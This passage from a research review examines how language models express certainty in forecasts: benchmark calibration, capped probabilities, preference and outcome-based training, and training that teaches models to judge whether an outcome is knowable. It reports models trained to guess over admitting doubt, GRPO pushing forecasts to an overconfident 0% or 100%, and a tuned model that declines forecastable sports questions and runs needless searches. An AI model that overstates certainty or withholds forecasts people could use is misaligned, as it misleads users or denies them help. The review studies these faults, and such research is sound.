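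Information seems to account for much of the difference. A May 2026 review by Metaculus reports that turning off search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. But for World Cup forecasts, web access improved the average score by only about 4%. Models that could search did so for only 84.5% of those forecasts, and one model searched less than half the time.

### How far apart the probabilities are

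Parity with human forecasters doesn't show whether a model separates near-certain events from toss-ups. Resolution is more informative, but few studies report it.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search results and no market price. About half of the questions were resolved after June 2025, and on these the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the average chance of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models got some information from the wording of each question, but not much.

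For Claude Opus, the score on the later questions splits like this:

0.012 (reliability) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty) = 0.193

The reliability figure is good, but the resolution is only about a sixth of the maximum, almost exactly the figure in Nel's table for Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi questions. The model was fairly well calibrated mostly because its forecasts stayed near the average. On questions resolved before 2025, whose outcomes it might have seen in training, its resolution was still only 0.048. The Claude models also tended to make their largest errors on the same questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to shared "hedged predictions".

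The date boundary in this study is flawed because Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026 and could include the outcomes of 480 questions that were too recent for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the later questions, so the flaw probably didn't inflate the results by much.

The World Cup forecasts were also well calibrated. Each gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Schröder and colleagues scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors for all three, so a forecast of one third each scores 0.667. Without any statistics in the prompt, the seven models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 a day before kickoff. With web access two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497, about the same as the bookmakers' 0.498. Betting odds appeared far more often in the models' written reasons when the models could search, so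 part of that accuracy may have come from the bookmakers.

The researchers found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence in the average of the seven models' probabilities. Averaging could hide one model's bias, but the models' forecasts were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.943, so it would have hidden little difference between them.

Each model also rated its overall confidence in a forecast from 0 to 1. The ratings weren't probabilities of being right, but they did pick out the easier matches:

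| | Least confident forecasts | Most confident forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (lower is better) | 0.620 | 0.423 |
| Most likely result was correct | 49.8% | 73.1% |

The least confident forecasts were barely better than an even split of one third for each outcome. The models could therefore tell close matches from one-sided ones, and their ratings reflected the difference. This skill is useful, but it only distinguishes between open claims, since even a strong favourite can lose.

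### Whether forecasters go to 99%

Models give probabilities near 0% and 100% when they have enough information. Murphy's agent achieved the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.026 on 200 market questions from ForecastBench. A forecaster who keeps every probability between 20% and 80% cannot score below 0.04, so many of the agent's forecasts must have been outside that range.

The agent's prompt included the current market price, so this result doesn't show that the agent worked out for itself which questions were nearly decided. A system that receives a price of 97% and answers 97% may not have judged how settled the question is. The price alone would have scored about 0.034, and the difference between that and the agent's score could be due to chance. Cassi's system and the other leading entries that Murphy examined also received the price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442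 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse on market questions than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it.

Some systems can't express certainty. Murphy's agent changes any probability above 98% to 98% and any below 2% to 2%. The highest probability it could give the eclipse of August 2027 is 98%, the same as for a strong favourite in an election. Such limits are common. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, 38% of the prize winners capped their probabilities, and those winners tended to score higher than the others.

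Capping forecasts makes sense for winning tournaments. If an event is certain, saying 98% gives a Brier score of 0.0004 instead of 0, a negligible difference in an average. Metaculus's scoring is harsher, but even there the cap lowers the score by only about 2 points on a question that goes as expected. If the unexpected happens, a forecaster who said 99.9% does 300 points worse than one who said 98%. A bot maker who suspects the model sometimes misreads questions is right to give up the 2 points. But the absence of 99% forecasts then reflects the scoring rule and the builder's caution, and is weak evidence of what the model could tell apart.

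According to Metaculus's review, bot makers repeatedly reported bots that submitted near-certain forecasts on open questions, apparently because the models took them to be already settled. These reports come from advice and online discussion and don't include a count of how often this happened. The mistake could have several causes, such as an old news story about a similar event. Its frequency would be worth measuring, since capping forecasts hides the mistake without correcting it.

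### Why these questions leave out settled claims

A prediction market needs traders who disagree, so a question with a known answer, such as when the next eclipse will occur, attracts none. Li and colleagues note that Polymarket's way of settling bets filters out "trivially-known questions". Alexander makes the same point about scoring, since a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow wouldn't impress anyone. Excluding such questions is sensible for a contest between forecasters, but they are the ones that would show whether a model treats settled claims as settled.

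Live benchmarks have a further reason to avoid settled claims. Epoch AI, which republishes ForecastBench's results, explains that asking about unknown outcomes removes the risk that a model has already seen the answer. The date of an eclipse, for example, is available in advance, and a model that has read it should use it.

A few settled questions would barely change a model's average score on a forecasting test. Suppose a test of 300 questions included three predicted eclipses, and a model gave each a 90% chance. Those forecasts would be too uncertain, and could make someone doubt whether to book a flight to see an eclipse, but together they would add only 0.0001 to the model's average Brier score. A system that matched superforecasters could have this fault without its leaderboard position changing.

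The low resolution on Polymarket and Kalshi isn't evidence that models fail to separate settled claims from open ones either. Those questions were hard to sort into likely and unlikely, and the Polymarket models were given only the question. If asked, the same models might have given a 99.9% chance to every predicted eclipse.

The benchmarks contain some questions about fixed but unknown facts, although they don't label them. One of Metaculus's spring questions was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In January the answer was mostly open. After 31 March the number was fixed, but only Tesla knew it. Researchers could use Metaculus's existing data to compare the two kinds of uncertainty by sorting such questions according to whether the outcome was already fixed on the day of the forecast.

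The World Cup test included one settled claim per match, that the result after 90 minutes would be a home win, a draw or an away win. This claim has the same structure as Aristotle's sentence about the sea battle. The models' probabilities for the three results always added up to 100%, or close enough that the program never had to adjust them. This was easy to get right, though, because the prompt specified the format.

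### A good number in a misleading sentence

Benchmarks score only the probability, not the wording around it. A model could give A a well-calibrated 55% chance, introduce it with "A is going to win", and get the same Brier score as if it had written "It's close, but A is slightly ahead". The earlier finding that GPT-5.4 can choose a suitable phrase for a given probability makes such a mismatch less likely, but in that test the model was given both the probability and a list of phrases to choose from.

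Schröder and colleagues studied the short explanations that came with 1,456 of the World Cup forecasts. The explanations gave more specific reasons when the models had web access. The share mentioning a team's recent form rose by 68 percentage points, and the share mentioning injuries or line-ups rose by 53. Football clichés and other claims without concrete support became 18 points less common. But the researchers sorted the explanations by the kind of evidence they mentioned, not by how certain they sounded, so we can't tell from these results whether the explanation for a 45% forecast sounded as uncertain as the forecast was.

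They also asked each model for the single most likely score. The models named a draw about 4 percentage points more often when the prompt asked for probabilities first than when it asked for the score first, although the average probability they gave to a draw was slightly lower. A model can be right to name 1–1 as the most likely score while giving a home win the highest probability, because the probability of a home win is spread over 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and other scores. But a reader who is told only "1–1" will think that a draw is the model's most likely result.

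The forecast about respiratory infections raises a similar problem. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that they would halve by 2040, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, so FutureSearch's number looks reasonable. But its explanation called the goal "an extraordinarily high bar" and the biology "brutal". Many people who read those words without the number would probably assume a chance well below 7%, which is about one in fourteen.

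## What training and prompting change

Developers can change both the probabilities a model gives and the words around them. Training a text predictor to be a chatbot already changes both, and it probably makes models sound more certain.

### Why raters' choices can favour certainty

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If they tend to choose "A will win" over "A is slightly ahead, but it's close", the model learns to drop the hedge.

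In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the human ratings developers use for preference training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The chatbots of the time seldom volunteered doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked them to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those chatbots are long out of date, but developers still use human preferences in training.

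The bias may matter more for open claims, because raters can't check them. A rater can look up the date of a past eclipse and mark down a confident mistake, but when an answer is about who will win in 2028, the rater has little to go on except the reasoning and the tone.

Automatic marking can have the same effect. Aggarwal cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), which argues that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If outcome A has a 55% chance, a model that names A earns 0.55 points on average, whether or not it adds "certainly", and a model that declines to answer earns none.

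A different marking scheme can change this. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and state its confidence, p, from 0 to 1. They used this reward:

right answer: 1 − (1 − p)²
wrong answer: −p²

The model was trained with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. Its accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before training and 35.8% after), but its expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. This shows that a reward can remove most of the original overconfidence, though not that preference training caused it.

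Guo and colleagues call the remaining low-confidence errors "aleatoric". The questions already had answers, though, so in the usual sense the uncertainty was epistemic.

They also trained a version that writes a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it reaches a doubtful step. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. A model that maximized its expected score would use the same marker for a half-remembered date and the result of a coin toss.

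### Matching hedges to a model's own agreement

Another approach is to train on how consistently a model answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It doesn't need an answer key:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
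3. Choose a hedge to match that share, based on studies of how people interpret such words. For example, 40–55% gives "possible", 80–90% gives "very likely" and anything above 90% gives "certain".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

The researchers did this with 5,654 trivia questions. They then scored how closely the certainty of each answer's wording matched the model's agreement with itself:

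faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the answer sounds − share of answers that agree|

They averaged the scores across different levels of agreement, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to agreement. GPT-5 judged how certain the answers sounded. These are the results for new questions from the same set:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | After tuning |
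|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Asking the models to hedge made them hedge more, but not in the right places. Tuning worked much better. After tuning, OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Some of the hedges were too strong. The method used "impossible" when at most 10% of the other answers agreed, so the tuned OLMo2 13B described 34% of its own answers as impossible and another 20% as almost impossible. One example was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The model was right only about 22% of the time, so its low confidence was reasonable, but "impossible" means an answer can't be right, which is stronger than low confidence. A model that picked different lottery numbers each time would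 learn to call every pick impossible, though any of them could come up. This is easy to fix, because another set of hedges, from "highly improbable" to "definite", worked just as well.

The problem is more serious for open claims. If A is only a slight favourite in tomorrow's match but the model names A all ten times, the training example would read "It is certain that A will win." This is worse than leaving out the hedge, because it teaches the model to present an open claim as settled. If the model named A six times out of ten, the hedge would be "likely", which is about right, but nothing ensures that the frequency of a model's guesses matches the real odds.

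Eikema and colleagues tested only questions that already had answers, and they warn that a tuned model can still be confidently wrong.

### Correcting the wording with an answer key

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also change a model's hedges, but they use an answer key. Other models first estimate how certain an answer would sound to different readers. A formula then corrects that estimate, a program finds hedges that convey the corrected level, and an editing model rewrites the answer with them. The formula is:

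logit(corrected certainty) = w × logit(original certainty) + b

Here logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the researchers choose w and b to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. In tests on five models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58% and faithfulness by up to 66%. "Faithfulness" here measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, so the 66% isn't comparable with Eikema and colleagues' scores.

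Because this method uses an answer key, it can make a model sound less certain when it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can't do this. But the formula makes the same correction to any two answers that sound equally certain. Suppose a model sounds 90% certain about eclipses, where it is always right, and about match winners, where it is right half the time. With equal numbers of each, the best correction lowers both from 90% to 75%. The model would then be well calibrated on average, but would sound too doubtful about eclipses and still too certain about matches.

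Yeh and colleagues' method can also start from other signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The method could separate claims about eclipses from claims about matches if one of those signals separates them.

### Why a yes-or-no outcome can teach a probability

Training on actual outcomes gives a model information that its own answers don't contain. The model gives a probability for an event, and a scoring rule computes a reward by comparing that probability with the outcome. Each outcome is only yes or no, but the right rule still favours probabilities between 0 and 1.

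Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. With the Brier score as the penalty, four possible forecasts do as follows:

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. For any true chance q and forecast p:

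average penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. This result depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were just the distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty in this example would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and the best forecast would be 100%.

This reward should in principle teach a model to give nearly 100% for a predicted eclipse and 50% for a coin toss, without anyone labelling either claim as settled or open. But it scores only the stated probability, so the model has no incentive to explain where any uncertainty comes from.

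One outcome is also weak evidence of the true chance. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a question asked in December about whether a SpaceX flight will succeed by June. In their simplified version, the answer depends on a test in February:

chance of success = (1 − π)α + πβ

Here π is the chance that the test goes well, α is the chance of a successful flight after a bad test, and β is the chance after a good one. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the chance in December is 78%. If the flight succeeds, the training label is just "yes", as it would be if the chance had been 99%. Over many similar events, the average outcome approaches the true chance, but events like US presidential elections are rare. For these, Lee and colleagues suggest also training on prediction-market prices.

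*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds another risk, that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely justifies what happened.

### What training on outcomes has improved

Models forecast better after training on outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, using the Brier score as the penalty. The prompts included news headlines from before the forecast date.

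Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Their reward was the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This rule penalizes near-certain mistakes much more than less confident ones. A model that gives 99.9% to something that doesn't happen scores −6.9, compared with −2.3 if it gives 90%.

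Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model with five different scoring rules on 7,076 questions. The table includes the copy trained with the Brier score (lower is better in both columns):

| Model and test | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
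| Qwen3 32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 965 questions from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

The first result comes from averaging seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the gain. But a version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199, so averaging is unlikely to explain all of it. Qwen3 32B had the most room to improve, because its original score was barely better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

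Despite these gains, the models may not have become much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, GPT-OSS 120B gave the higher probability to the one that happened in 72.5% of pairs before training and 75.1% after. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained copies gave low probabilities more often than the original did, so some of the improvement could have come from giving lower probabilities to events in general. Turtel and colleagues estimate, though, that the copy trained with the Brier score also made better use of relevant information.

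Honest forecasts score best under all five rules, but the copies trained with them still behaved differently. The copy trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error, 0.043, and the one trained with the Brier score was best at ranking events. Most rules had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### When outcome training makes forecasts too certain

The training method can cancel the benefit of a good scoring rule. GRPO, a common method, has the model make several forecasts for the same event and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores.

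Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast's penalty is 0.01 lower if the event happens and 0.19 higher if it doesn't. On average, the 100% forecast gains 0.009 and loses 0.019, so 90% is the better forecast. But dividing the difference by the spread of the two penalties makes every win and loss the same size. Because the 100% forecast wins nine times out of ten, training then pushes the model towards certainty.

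The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues fit this explanation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. In one case, the model trained with standard GRPO considered whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Its reasoning described the probability as "almost zero", but its forecast was exactly zero, which treats an open claim as settled.

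Lee and colleagues regard forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. That suspicion is reasonable for the contested questions in prediction markets. But a forecast close to 100% is appropriate for a predicted eclipse, and training a model to avoid extreme forecasts could make it hedge about settled claims.

The choice of training questions could also affect how well a model recognises nearly settled claims. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained a model to search for evidence before forecasting, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. They kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, which removed those that traders considered nearly settled. The model therefore had little practice at recognising when near-certainty is correct.

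Training cut that model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Its overall score was 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The trained model may have improved partly by moving its forecasts towards 50%.

Afifi and colleagues' reward also discourages a model from declining to forecast. A forecast of 50% earns 0.75 points whatever happens, while giving no forecast earns 0.55. After training, the share of questions with a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Some of the missing forecasts were probably unfinished attempts, not refusals, but the reward gives a model no incentive to reply that nobody can know.

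### A forecast with a spread

Calibration learned on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested the *Future-as-Label* model on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Its calibration error was 0.159, compared with 0.097 for the original Qwen3 32B, so the training appears to have made calibration worse on these questions.

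Dai and colleagues instead leave the forecasting model unchanged and train a much smaller one to correct its forecasts. The smaller model, called a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, takes the question and the original forecast and produces a range of possible probabilities with a weight for each. The weighted average is the corrected forecast, and a narrower spread means a firmer forecast.

The curves that describe these ranges are called beta distributions. Two of them, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), both average 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the second has one of 20. Training on yes-or-no outcomes can't show the model which to use, because the score depends only on the average. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator on human forecasts, using the spread of people's forecasts for Metaculus questions and how much the price had moved over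 time for Polymarket questions.

On 1,614 new questions, the calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. A simple correction formula of the kind Yeh and colleagues use lowered them to 0.129 and 0.034, so most of the gain came from general rescaling. The calibrator had a clearer advantage on Kalshi questions. It cut Qwen3 32B's calibration error there from 0.097 to 0.059, while the simple formula raised it to 0.148.

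Dai and colleagues call the width of the range epistemic uncertainty, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. But the width doesn't show whether an outcome is settled. The range for a fair coin should be narrow whether the coin has already landed under a cup or hasn't been tossed yet.

### Asking first whether anyone can know

Aggarwal used prompting and training to target knowability directly. The prompt described earlier, which said to judge how knowable an outcome is before acting, reduced the answer rate on the share-price questions from 54.0% to 10.2%.

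To test whether any extra instruction would have made the models more careful, Aggarwal replaced the request to judge knowability with an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent. The rate fell only to 47.6%, and some models answered more often, apparently because they interpreted diligence as using the data. The request to judge knowability therefore seems to have caused most of the change.

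Aggarwal then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on 540 invented cases. Most were about dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars, and none were about shares, cryptocurrency or weather. Half of the unanswerable cases included a panel of useless indicators. Other similar cases had a panel that contained the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

The trained model answered none of the 40 original share-price questions, with or without the panel. With only 40 cases, the true rate at which it answers such questions could still be as high as about 9%. It answered every matching question that the data could settle. But when it had only two prices to go on, it chose a useless web search in 27 of the 40 cases, when it should have declined.

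A further round of preference training cut those searches to one. Aggarwal used pairs of responses in which the preferred one declined to answer and the other gave a tempting forecast or ran a search. Preference training can therefore make a model more willing to admit that nobody knows, if the preferred responses admit it.

### Whether the model had only learned to avoid "will"

Aggarwal also gave the trained model the 240-question test described earlier, which mixes the tenses. These are the results for the two most revealing groups:

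| Questions | Declined by a model that avoids the future | Declined by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, about the future (such as when an alarm will ring) | About 100% | 0% |
| Unanswerable, about the present (such as a covered die) | About 0% | 100% |

The trained model answered 95.8% of the answerable future questions. Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect separation, was 0.97 for questions about the present and 1.00 for questions about the future. A second training run had the same J scores and rates of declining. These results are good evidence that the model learned more than a rule about tense, though it may still have relied on words such as "fair" and "covered".

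The result is weaker evidence that the model can separate settled claims from open ones, because declining counts as correct for both the covered die and the untossed coin. Of the 54 unanswerable questions about the present, 39 involved missing knowledge, and the model declined them all.

Declining is also unhelpful for open claims that people can forecast. Aggarwal's training data included 24 questions about future matches, all with declining as the correct response. Removing those examples made little difference. The model still declined most sports questions, so it had apparently learned to do so from the dice and coin examples as well.

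### When the prompt leaves no room to reason

The trained model's performance depended heavily on the answer format. The model wrote out its reasoning whenever the prompt had a place for it, but gave none when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. With the second format, J fell to 0.54 for cryptocurrency, 0.04 for sport and −0.08 for weather in the main training run. Across all the runs, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Aggarwal cautions that the comparisons don't completely separate the effect of the format from that of the questions.

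The same format also weakened the results of the tense test. The model now declined only 20–28% of the unanswerable questions about the present, but it still rarely declined answerable questions about the future.

Most failures on unanswerable questions were pointless searches. However, in one run without the 24 sports examples, the model answered all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, giving probabilities an average of 18.5 points away from 50%. This closely resembles the overconfidence that the training was meant to prevent.

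The training also made the model's probabilities less accurate. Without reasoning, its stated confidence on answerable questions averaged 84.0%, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. When it could reason, it stated about 90% confidence and was right 95.8% of the time. The likely cause is that every answerable training case had a target of either 90% or 10%, so the training included no examples of moderate confidence.

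The model made the opposite error on some of the matching share-price questions, where the data showed that the answer was "yes". It gave exactly 50% for 4 of these 11 questions when the prompt contained only two prices, and for 9 when it contained the full panel. In one such answer, it correctly reasoned that the price had risen and the answer was yes, but still gave 50%.

### How the three signals treat the same question

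None of these studies compares the three kinds of training on matched settled and open claims. Based on how the methods work, these are the responses we might expect. The table assumes that the model knows the eclipse time, always names A as the winner, and would put A's chance at 55%:

| Question | Trained on agreement | Trained on outcomes | Trained on knowability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the 2027 eclipse peak at 10:07 Universal Time? | "It is certain" | Close to 100%, if training included such claims | Answers yes |
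| Will A win the 2028 election? | "It is certain that A will win" | 55% | Declines |
| Is the die under the cup showing an even number? | A hedge that depends on how often it guesses "even" | 50% | Declines |
| Will the next roll be even? | A hedge that depends on how often it guesses "even" | 50% | Declines |

Training on agreement doesn't teach the difference between settled and open claims, and it can make the model treat an open claim as certain. Training on outcomes can teach suitable probabilities for both, but the published gains come mostly from open questions and may partly reflect general caution. Training on knowability comes closest to teaching the difference, because the model learns to answer the question about the alarm and decline the one about the coin toss. But it also learns to withhold useful forecasts, such as A's 55%.

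None of the three methods gives the model a reason to treat the two dice differently. A developer could change this by also rewarding the right explanation, that one die has already landed and the other hasn't. Aggarwal's training cases are balanced between the present and the future, so they probably include both kinds of question already and would need only new model answers.
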